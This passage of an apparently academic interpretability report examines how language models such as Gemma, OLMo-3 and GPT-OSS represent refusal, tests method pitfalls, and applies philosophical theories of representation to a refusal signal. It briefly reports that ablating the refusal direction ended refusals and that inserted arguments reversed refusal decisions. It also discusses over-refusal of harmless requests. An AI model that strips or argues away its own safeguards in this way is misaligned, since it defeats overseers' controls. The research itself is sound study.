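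To compare the effects of the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues chose 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts so that Gemma, without steering, refused exactly half of each. Strong steering along any of the directions made it refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the benign ones. At lower strengths, the results were mostly similar across directions, with refusals of harmful and benign prompts rising together. In signal detection terms, steering mainly lowers the model's threshold for refusing and does little to improve its sensitivity to the difference between harmful and benign prompts.

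The directions did differ in how they made the model refuse. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses but change the style of the refusal.

The ablation results fit this conclusion less well. Removing any of the seven directions that came from safety-related prompts cut Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to 15% or less, while removing any of the other four left the rate between 34% and 45%. In Llama-3.1-8B, no ablation brought the rate below 35%, and two raised it above 60%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to redundant paths to refusal. Strong steering may make the directions look more alike than they are, because it makes the model refuse nearly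 every prompt.

For each of eleven kinds of refusal, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 517 features were on all eleven lists, so over half of each list was common to every kind of refusal. The rest included features for particular topics or styles.

This looks like a shared refusal process with many inputs. If so, its input $z$ cannot be harm alone, because the model also declines harmless requests that it is unable to fulfill, such as transcribing an audio file. The process could still read H for harmful requests and other concept features for the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs show a similar structure, in which many specific dangers feed a general feature for harmful requests. Each input to the refusal process would have to pass the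 readout test separately.

### A module built late, in a narrow channel

A module that a network acquires after learning its concepts may still be connected to them. OLMo-3 is unusually useful for studying this because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson found that by the end of pretraining, the model's moral directions had a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretraining form. The first round of training after pretraining rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they barely moved after that.

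The refusal direction has no comparable history. Its cosine with its precursor in the base model is 0.155, so only about 2.4% of its squared length lies along that precursor. The cosine is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions fall below 0.070. Noise in the estimates does not explain why it is so low, because directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The precursor settled into its final form over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, but its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

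Joad and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse a fair number of requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. This is compatible with a low cosine, which shows that the base model separates harmful from harmless prompts along a different direction. The base model's later layers might already respond to the chat model's refusal direction if something activates it. Adding OLMo-3's final refusal direction to its base model would test this.

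The refusal direction also occupies a narrow channel, in two senses. The model decides at the control token just before its reply, where activations vary along few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If 15 axes had equal variance and all others had none, the ratio would be 15. At the control token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, compared with over 40 at tokens inside the text. The other three models had ratios from 8.6 to 12.8. In addition, the activations vary very little along the refusal direction itself, which ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable random directions. The precursor in the base model ranks at about the 37th percentile.

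The narrow token position isn't unique to refusal, because the direction for moral judgment is at the same token. The low variance is specific to the refusal direction and may help explain why ablating it does so little damage elsewhere. But neither property shows what determines the activation along the direction. The strength of H is a single number, so a channel with 15 effective dimensions can easily carry it. Late training doesn't show this either, because a new process can take its input from old concepts.

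### Modules that use each other's results

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that large language models develop modules without being designed to. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

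They then ablated each task's neurons, replacing their activity with the values from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language and weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

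None of the tasks involved refusal, although two of the social ones concerned norms, including moral judgment. So the study makes it more plausible that refusal could have a module, but does not show this. Saha and colleagues' work on subspaces also suggests that neurons may be the wrong unit for finding such a module.

Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. But the physical reasoning questions are written in English, so a model cannot answer them without processing language. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the text and that the reasoning neurons work on the result. If that is right, a reasoning module can depend on language for its input even though ablating the neurons most important for grammar hardly affects it. Refusal could depend on the concept of harm in the same way and still look like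 a separate module in an ablation test.

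## Can the choice of method decide the answer in advance?

Details of method can reverse a result. Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction from the weights ended the model's refusals, but removing it from the activations at one layer made the model refuse more often. Worse, some methods cannot distinguish a readout from a free-standing switch, because they give the same result for both.

### Two directions from the same prompts

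A harm direction and a refusal direction can have a high cosine because they often come from much the same prompts. The harm direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average on refused prompts minus the average on answered ones. A well-trained chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the two subtractions give nearly the same result. A high cosine therefore doesn't show by itself that refusal reads harm.

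Suppose a network has a harm feature $f$ and a refusal feature $s$, both of length one and at right angles, and each is either fully on or off. The network refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The subtractions then give

$$\text{harm direction} = f + 0.8\,s, \qquad \text{refusal direction} = 0.8\,f + s.$$

Their cosine is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98, although the features themselves have a cosine of 0.

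In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between the refusal and harm directions at the prompt, but calls this result "close to tautological" because the contrasts used to compute the two directions overlap. While the model writes out its reasoning, the cosine is 0.49. The lower figure is more informative, though it also has a problem, described below.

The remedy is to hold one factor fixed. In the example, subtracting answered harmful prompts from refused harmful prompts gives $s$ alone, and subtracting refused harmless prompts from refused harmful ones gives $f$ alone. Reblitz-Richardson built the moral-judgment direction this way, by comparing approving with disapproving answers to scenarios that had the same correct label. The method depends on the model's mistakes, so it works least well on models that make few. The prompts a model gets wrong may also differ from the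 others in another way, such as sentence form.

### Small overlaps in a narrow channel

A low cosine can also mislead, because it may still be well above chance. If activity varies equally in $n$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a given $k$-dimensional subspace contains about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of a random direction's length. For a three-dimensional subspace of OLMo-3's 4,096-dimensional stream, that share would be about 0.03, so an overlap of 0.3 would be about ten times the chance level.

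But activity rarely varies equally in all dimensions. The participation ratio, introduced with the refusal channel above, estimates how many dimensions the activity effectively uses. For two axes with variances 9 and 1, it is $(9+1)^2/(81+1) = 1.2$, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis. At the token just before OLMo-3's reply, the ratio is 14.7, so the expected overlap of a random direction with a three-dimensional subspace is $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$.

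Reblitz-Richardson tested whether an overlap measured at this token could reveal moral content at all. The test was a positive control, a case where the answer should be yes. It took three directions for moral content, each from a different dataset, and measured how much of each lay in the span of the other two. The overlaps were between 0.40 and 0.47, but random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activity reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile, so the known moral directions scored no better than chance. A low score for the refusal direction at this token would therefore not have shown that it lacked moral content.

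Similarly, the cosine of 0.10 between refusal and moral judgment in OLMo-3 is not evidence that the model actively keeps the two directions apart. It is what one would expect of two unrelated directions, since roughly a third of random pairs in a channel this narrow would have a cosine that small. Reblitz-Richardson infers active separation because 0.10 is below a chance level of 0.41, but that level is again a 95th percentile, so most random pairs would fall below it too. GPT-OSS has an even narrower channel during its reasoning, with a participation ratio of 5.1. Two random directions in that channel would typically have a cosine of about 0.44, so the 0.49 between refusal and harm is also weak evidence.

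Changes in activity also need to be compared with changes along random directions. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted increasingly strong arguments that a request was benign into GPT-OSS's reasoning, activity along the refusal direction moved steadily toward compliance. Activity along about one in five random directions moved just as far. The model's changed replies are still evidence that it responds to arguments, but the movement along the refusal direction adds no further evidence.

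Other models have a few dimensions with very large variance. One dimension holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5, and Reblitz-Richardson found that random directions there could overlap with the moral subspace by as much as 0.92. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. Deleting the outlying dimensions is also a reasonable correction, but in one comparison the two corrections gave opposite results. The refusal direction's overlap with the moral subspace was above the controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after deletion (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When the corrections disagree, it is better to measure at another position, or to swap the content and see whether refusal changes.

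### Harm that a probe can find and refusal does not need

Probes have a similar weakness, since they can find information that the behavior does not require. A clear recent example comes from Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. A quantity called the step size controls how much each token writes into that state. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a probe on the step size separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.95, even when the prompts were matched for wording.

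The researchers then fixed the step size at its average, so it no longer carried any information about the prompt. The model refused 23 of 24 test requests, compared with 22 before. The researchers therefore call the step size a "readout", meaning a place where harm is visible but does not control behavior, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in this report.

The experiment shows that refusal does not need the harm information in the step size, but refusal may still use that information when it is available. After the freeze, a probe could still identify harm perfectly at the block's output, so the information was reaching that point by other routes, which may have compensated for the loss. To find out whether refusal needs harm information at all, the researchers would have to remove it from every route at once.

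In OLMo-3, among the directions that separate moral from neutral text, the one with the most variance captured 97% of the average difference between the two. Yet in the swaps described earlier, this direction alone transferred almost none of the effect on judgment or refusal. Later layers may barely use a large difference between two sets of activations.

### How hard to push

Intervening on the network avoids these problems, but the researcher has to choose how large the intervention should be. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that the typical length of a transformer's attention output is 0.79 and that of its residual stream is 22.0. If a researcher adds a vector half as long as the existing activity at each place, the one added to the residual stream is about 28 times larger. With vectors scaled this way, steering worked over a wider range at the attention output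 than in the residual stream. When the researchers instead added the same vector at the same absolute size, the two places gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the earlier difference came from the size of the vector rather than where it was added.

A large enough vector may also change behavior regardless of its direction. In RWKV-6, another model without attention, steering along the refusal direction at one site lowered compliance with harmful requests by 30 percentage points. A random vector of the same length raised compliance by 35 points, and the text stayed coherent. Like Llama's failed reply-inversion test, this result shows that steering experiments need random vectors of the same length as a control, preferably at several strengths.

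The behavior being tested also needs room to change. In the tests described earlier, inserted arguments could reverse GPT-OSS's decisions in both directions. A first attempt to argue the model out of refusing had failed on all 7 requests, which made it look as though reasoning could push it only toward refusing. But the model already refused those requests firmly, whereas its answers to harmless requests were open to change. A result of 0 out of 7 is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The reversals appeared once the test used arguments ranging from weak to strong.

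An interchange intervention sets a feature to a value from a real prompt but leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the combination may be one that no prompt produces.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a combination can create a false result. Their three-unit example fits network D well. Let the first unit hold the shared harm feature H, which has no connection to refusal. Let the third hold the private detector P. The second unit is 0 on every prompt but has a strong connection to refusal:

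$$R = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

A harmless prompt gives (0, 0, 0) and a harmful one gives (1, 0, 1). Now suppose a researcher searches for a direction that controls refusal and finds $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. On ordinary prompts, activity along $v$ follows H perfectly. Swapping it from the harmful prompt into the harmless one gives

$$(0, 0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad R = 1.$$

The swap activates the second unit, which no prompt ever activates, and this makes the network refuse. The researcher mistakes the refusal for evidence that refusal reads H. D therefore passes a test that was supposed to tell it apart from A.

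Checking the size of the change would not reveal the mistake. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations, so it can activate an unused pathway while the change stays within the normal range of sizes.

A better check is to split $v$ into its parts. Swapping only the first unit leaves refusal at 0, because that unit has no connection to refusal. Swapping only the second also has no effect, because that unit is 0 on both prompts. Swapping both units in full has no effect either, but swapping only the part of their activity that lies along $v$ does change refusal.

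Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model too. They used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Swapping one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire activity increased it by 8%.

If swapping only the activity along a direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole state at that location, that is a warning sign, but it does not prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole-state swap. Other activity at the same location may partly cancel the effect of a genuine cause when everything is swapped together.

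*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a dispute that the examples also led to, about what an illusion is. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions. Both they and Jørgensen and colleagues argued that the illusions depend on how causality is defined. If a cause is anything an experimenter can use to control the output, $v$ qualifies. But the question here is what sets refusal when the network processes a prompt normally, and $v$ does not.

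### Matching any network to any algorithm

So far, every swap has assumed that a concept lies along a direction or in a flat subspace. A network might encode harm in a more complicated way. It seems reasonable, then, to let researchers first re-describe the activations with a more flexible function $\phi$, provided that it is invertible. They swap the coordinate that stands for harm and convert the result back:

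$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x_{\text{base}})\ \text{with its harm coordinate taken from}\ \phi(x_{\text{source}})\big).$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the ordinary swap along a direction. The researchers hypothesize that the network runs a particular algorithm, such as "decide whether the request is harmful, then refuse if it is". They look for a $\phi$ under which each swap changes the network's output as it would if the network ran that algorithm.

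Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. From each layer, there are activations that lead to every possible output.
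4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for randomly initialized transformers with exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce practically any output.

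The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The second condition ensures that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can act as a lookup table that finds the value the algorithm would compute from that input and puts it in the chosen coordinate. The spare units keep a record of the algorithm's earlier variables. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ uses this record to select activations from which the remaining layers will produce the algorithm's new output. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. $\phi$ therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to give each input distinct activations and be able to produce every output.

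With unrestricted maps, "refusal reads harm" would be true of all these networks, so it would not tell us how any of them works. D and A give the same outputs, so each would match the other's algorithm perfectly. Even network B, which responds only to wording, could pass as reading harm. Its refusals differ from A's on 50 of the 1,000 prompts, but they fit an algorithm that decides whether a request is harmful and then reverses the decision on those 50. In that algorithm, changing the harm variable changes refusal.

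In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used the sentences about two names and Pythia, a family of small language models. With a flexible $\phi$, they matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also found matches in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they break its fifth condition. With a rotation, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training its quality roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

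A match can exist and still be hard to find. In a different task, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy, chance level for a yes-or-no answer, under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their flexible maps were still too small to find a match.

### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and still think that causal matching can define what it means to run an algorithm. An experimenter can use a perfect map, however complicated, to control the network in the algorithm's terms. In their view, the map may still lack explanatory value. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behavior we have already recorded, and an arbitrary map doesn't help with either kind of prediction.

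They illustrate this with a task in which a child sees two pairs of pictures and says whether both pairs show the same relation ("same" or "different"). A child who has learned to compare pairs in general should also succeed with arrows after practicing on shapes and faces. If the child fails with arrows, it was too generous to say that the child had learned to compare pairs in general. Sutter and colleagues found a similar failure in their own maps. A flexible $\phi$ trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names, which suggests that it had memorized much of what it appeared to find in the network.

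The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. One reason to do so is that each part of a transformer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information in linear form. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can do so. But researchers have mostly looked for linear variables, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linearity too, but say they cannot formally justify it. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so even linear maps may have learned part of the answer.

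Requiring linearity also doesn't distinguish A from D. A rotation can use a blend of H and P as its harm coordinate, as with the harm direction in the reply-inversion experiments. Swapping that blend makes D behave exactly as if it ran A's algorithm.

Another restriction is to prefer simple algorithms. Suppose network A wrongly represents a request to kill a Python process as harmful. An algorithm with a special category for such requests would fit A perfectly but would not count this as a mistake. The simpler algorithm, which tests for harm, fits slightly less well but lets us say the network got this request wrong. Geiger and colleagues expect simpler algorithms to predict better in general. Preferring simplicity doesn't help us distinguish A from D, though, because A's algorithm is simpler than D's and fits both networks on every prompt so far.

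Testing on new cases can distinguish between them if the cases are different enough, as in concept revision. If only H responds to the new knowledge, D's judgment and refusal disagree. A's algorithm cannot produce this disagreement because a single harm variable determines both outputs, so the match fails. New prompts of the old kind would not have revealed this failure. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps succeeded on held-out examples similar to the training examples and failed only when the names were new. A researcher who fits a harm direction on requests about fraud should therefore test it on other kinds of harm, and on harms that the network learned about after its refusal training.

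## If a direction reads a concept, does it mean that concept?

Suppose a refusal direction passes every test that network A would pass, so the shared harm feature H sets its value. We then know what causes activity along the direction, but not whether that activity represents harm, so that a high value means "this request is harmful".

A thermostat illustrates the difference between reading a concept and meaning it. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The circuit depends on temperature, but its closing could mean "it is cold", "heat on", both or nothing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal temperature, but that doesn't settle what the closed circuit means.

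Suppose a draft chills the thermostat's strip and closes the circuit while the rest of the room stays warm. If the closed circuit means "the room is cold", it is false. If it means "heat on", it is a command, which can't be true or false, and the heat was just unnecessary. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains the difference with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When an inventory doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list, but when a shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what was put in the bag. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the shopping list directive.

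### One refusal in three networks

Now suppose a model refuses the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" Networks A, B and D could all do this. A would refuse only if H misclassified the request, and D only if its private detector P did, although H and P classified all of the original 1,000 prompts correctly. B would refuse because the word "kill" sets its wording feature W to 1.

| Network | Cause of the refusal | Answer to "Is this request harmful?" | Change that ends the refusal |
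|---|---|---|---|
| A | H is 1 | Yes | Set H to 0 |
| B | W is 1, while H is 0 | No | Set W to 0 |
| D | P is 1, while H is 0 | No | Set P to 0 |

In A, H falsely represents the request as harmful, though the refusal direction might still only carry a command. In B, W correctly represents the wording as alarming, and H correctly represents the request as harmless. If B misrepresents anything, the error must be in what its refusal signal means, and theories of content differ on what that is.

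### Information, and the job a state was recruited for

Chalmers divides the facts these theories draw on into facts about information, which depends on a state's causes, and facts about use, which depends on its effects. He says philosophers widely believe that neither kind is enough alone.

The refusal signal shows why information is not enough. The information that refusal $R$ carries about a property $Z$ is the amount by which learning $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$:

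$$I(R;Z) = U(Z) - U(Z \mid R),$$

where $U$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Half of the 1,000 prompts are harmful and half have alarming wording, so the uncertainty about each property starts at 1 bit.

| Network | Information about harm | Information about wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| B | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| D | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

In every network, refusal carries a lot of information about both properties. If carrying information were enough for meaning, all three signals would mean both "harmful" and "alarmingly worded". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a more extreme case. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

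The philosopher Fred Dretske added a requirement about a state's history. In Stephen Stich's summary, an internal state C indicates some condition F, and conditioning then makes C cause a movement M because C indicates F. C then has the function of indicating F, and therefore represents F. This function makes error possible. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell, whose ring still means that someone has pushed the button because that is what the bell is for. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske wanted functions that arise without anyone's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions learning as one possible source of such functions, so a network's training could presumably supply them too.

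In network A, the obvious candidate for C is H. If H already indicated harm before safety training, and the training let it control refusal for that reason, then H has the function of indicating harm and misrepresents the Python request. The refusal direction is harder to classify because this outline of Dretske's theory doesn't specify where C ends and M begins. The direction also misrepresents the request if it is a late stage of C, but if it is the first stage of M, it is part of refusing and doesn't represent harm.

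In D, training recruited P, so P misrepresents the request as harmful while H correctly represents it as harmless. D's refusal can therefore be about harm even if the shared harm feature doesn't contribute to it.

B raises a problem that Dretske's own example also illustrates. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, so they swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. A bar magnet can send them up instead. The internal magnets have then misrepresented the direction of oxygen-poor water if their function is to indicate it, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Similarly, W indicates alarming words without exception and harm in 95% of cases. Training kept the link from W to refusal because alarming words usually came with harm, but it is unclear whether that gives W the function of indicating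 harm or only the words. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point to a better theory.

### What the users of a signal need

Millikan's account avoids some of this difficulty by starting with the systems that use a signal. The proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A signal's descriptive content is the condition that must hold for the systems that use it to perform their functions as designed.

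Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The leopard call makes monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call is true in the circumstances where the response would help the monkey survive. If a paper kite sets off the eagle call, the call still means that there is an eagle, so it is false.

In a chat model, later layers use the refusal signal to produce a refusal. Suppose training kept this arrangement because it prevented the model from helping with harm. Refusing serves that purpose only if the request is harmful, so activity along the refusal direction means "this request is harmful" in A, B and D. All three therefore misrepresented the Python request, even though B's signal does not depend on H. On this view, a separate switch can mean harm without reading the network's concept of harm.

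How often the signal is wrong also matters little to what it means. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A refusal signal can therefore mean harm even if the model often refuses harmless requests.

The signal's meaning depends on what training rewarded. If the people grading responses approved of refusing harmless prompts with alarming wording, then refusal succeeded whenever a request sounded dangerous. The signal would mean something closer to "this request sounds dangerous", which would be true of the Python request. Two networks with identical weights could therefore have signals with different meanings because they were trained differently. No experiment on their activations would reveal the difference, so a researcher would need the training data and the graders' instructions.

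It is also unclear whether training creates proper functions in Millikan's sense, since it adjusts one set of weights instead of copying successful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Garson's proposal that selective retention without copying could count as selection. If that proposal is wrong, the account may not apply to individual networks at all.

### Signals that describe and command

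Millikan also gives a reason not to choose between "this is harmful" and "refuse". When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. The call is directive because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. It is also descriptive because it can serve that function properly only if there is food. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations. They are simpler than a description plus a command, because the chick responds to the call directly, without having to form a belief about food, consult a desire to eat and draw a conclusion.

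A refusal signal could work in the same way. On the Python request, its description ("this is harmful") would be false, and its command ("refuse") would cause an unhelpful refusal. The model would then be making both mistakes at once, although they seemed to be alternatives.

The harm features in A and D would differ in this respect. Millikan considers a bee that marks the location of nectar on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there, the mark is both descriptive and directive. P is like this, because D uses it only for refusing. A uses H both for refusing and for answering questions about harm, so H is a better candidate for being purely descriptive. But Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan's theory, combined with the main commitments of similar theories, makes every representation both descriptive and directive. H would then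 be directive too, and this way of distinguishing it from P would fail.

In a real model, a researcher can check whether computations other than refusal use the direction. The earlier ablations are consistent with only refusal using it in OLMo-3, but in Llama-3.1 moral judgment may use it too, which would give the direction a purely descriptive use as well.

A signal that causes refusals isn't necessarily a command either. Ward (2026) argues that a directive representation, or command, has to help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions, and that its contribution must be separable from any particular behavior. If activity along the refusal direction only triggers the words "I'm sorry, but I can't", it isn't a command to withhold help. It would be a better candidate if it made the model withhold help in whatever way the situation allowed.

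The evidence is mixed. The multiple-choice experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the refusal direction does more than produce stock phrases, but in the reply-inversion task it may only have promoted the word "No". Researchers could better assess Ward's condition by blocking a model's usual refusal phrases and checking whether the same direction still leads it to withhold the dangerous information.

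### What explains success

Nicholas Shea holds that representations are internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in ways that help a system perform a task. These states have content because their relations to the world help explain how the system performs the task. The system must perform the task robustly, and learning, selection or a similar process must have stabilized that performance.

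In A and D, the task is plausibly to refuse harmful requests, and the correlation between the refusal signal and harm helps explain why the networks succeed. The signal therefore represents harm, and it misrepresents the Python request. A signal that commands refusal could also help explain their success, so this doesn't rule out that the refusal direction carries a command.

On Shea's account, B's signal could represent either harm or alarming wording, depending on how we describe what training stabilized, as on Millikan's account. Shea gives special weight to information that explains success without relying on some further correlation. B's sensitivity to alarming words explains its 475 correct refusals only because those words usually accompany harm. This favors harm as the content, which would make the signal wrong about the Python request. But B does not robustly refuse harmful requests,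 since it answers all 25 that are plainly worded. It robustly refuses requests that contain alarming words. If that is its task, the signal correctly represents the wording.

### Testing whether a representation is wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, converts ideas that these theories share into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activity represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

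1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher reduces it, leaves information about other properties unchanged and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a case the network got wrong, corrects the internal representation and checks whether the output improves.

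Harding illustrates this with BERT, an early language model, and the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activity so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun should then make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, at least for the part of the network that was changed.

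A correction has to bring the predictions of suitable probes closer to the truth. Harding measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the true label is certain, this equals

$$-\log_2 q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to the true label. Suppose a probe gives the Python request a 10% chance of being harmless. The divergence is 3.3 bits. If an intervention raises the chance to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.3 bits. Every plausible probe for harm should improve in this way, while probes for other properties should give nearly the same results as before.

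The correction is more informative when applied at a stage before the refusal direction. Applying it to the refusal direction itself would end the refusal in all three networks whether the activity was a false description or a command, so we would learn little about which it was.

In A, setting H to 0 makes the network answer the question and also changes its judgment to "harmless", as it should if the network had misrepresented harm. In D, H is already correct. Setting P to 0 ends the refusal without changing the judgment, so the error was in a private representation of harm. In B, H is also correct. Setting W to 0 ends the refusal, but this corrects an error only if W represents harm. If W represents wording, the intervention has replaced a true value with a false one.

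Harding's requirement to leave other information alone counts against treating W as a representation of harm. W is a single value, so a researcher cannot change what it indicates about harm without also changing what it indicates about wording. On this test, B's refusal is better explained as the unhelpful effect of a correct representation of wording. On Millikan's account, W does represent harm, because what it represents depends on what the refusal is for rather than on the variable that triggers it.

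Harding's conditions also depend on the task that the researcher specifies. Some brain activity responds to both faces and face-like objects. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that this activity misrepresents the objects as faces only if we assume that faces are what matters to the organism, or if we restrict how other systems can decode the activity. Similarly, B's refusal of the Python request is an error if the task is to refuse harmful requests, but not if the task is to refuse requests with alarming words.

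### Does misrepresentation belong among the conditions?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to Harding's third condition and proposes an account of representation that doesn't require the possibility of error. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

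Harding includes misrepresentation to help explain why systems fail. Yetman replies that failure depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. For example, someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they hold it facing the wrong way. A map that shows only the highways correctly still works well for someone who stays on them.

Suppose a version of network A has a graded harm feature that gives the Python request an accurate low value of 0.1, but the network refuses anything above 0.05. It refuses the request because the threshold is too low, even though it represented the request correctly. So the refusal of a harmless request doesn't by itself show that anything inside the model was false.

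This is a good objection to inferring misrepresentation from failure, but a weaker one to the condition itself. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and describes it as one source of failure among others. Chalmers suggests that a theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but that this possibility doesn't help determine what a particular state means. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise calls the condition redundant for its own account of belief. The Python question remains even without the condition, because a state that represents harm may still be wrong when it is active on a harmless request.

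Yetman's other conditions give a fairly clear answer for B. Its refusals follow alarming wording robustly but stop following harm when someone rephrases the request, so its signal represents wording. A and D track harm across both kinds of wording, so their signals represent harm. However, Yetman limits the account to descriptive representations, so it can help decide between "harmful" and "alarmingly worded" but doesn't cover the possibility that the refusal direction means only "refuse".

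### What "inherits its meaning" can claim

It is tempting to say that a readout inherits its meaning from the concept it reads. The accounts support different versions of this claim.

On Dretske's account, the safest claim is that the refusal in A happens because of a state whose function is to indicate harm. The direction has that function only if it is part of the indicator rather than the response. On Millikan's account, the direction may well mean harm, but "inherits" is misleading because the meaning comes from what the later layers need. B's direction could have the same meaning even if there is nothing for it to inherit that meaning from.

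Shea's account more readily allows inheritance. In A, the refusal signal correlates with harm because H does, and both correlations can be part of the same explanation of why the network refuses the right requests. If refusing harmful requests is the task that training stabilized, we can fairly say that the signal gets its connection to harm from H. Harding's tests can support the narrower claim that a given state represents harm for the task of refusing. The tests don't require the rest of the network to use the same state to represent harm, so P can pass them in D.

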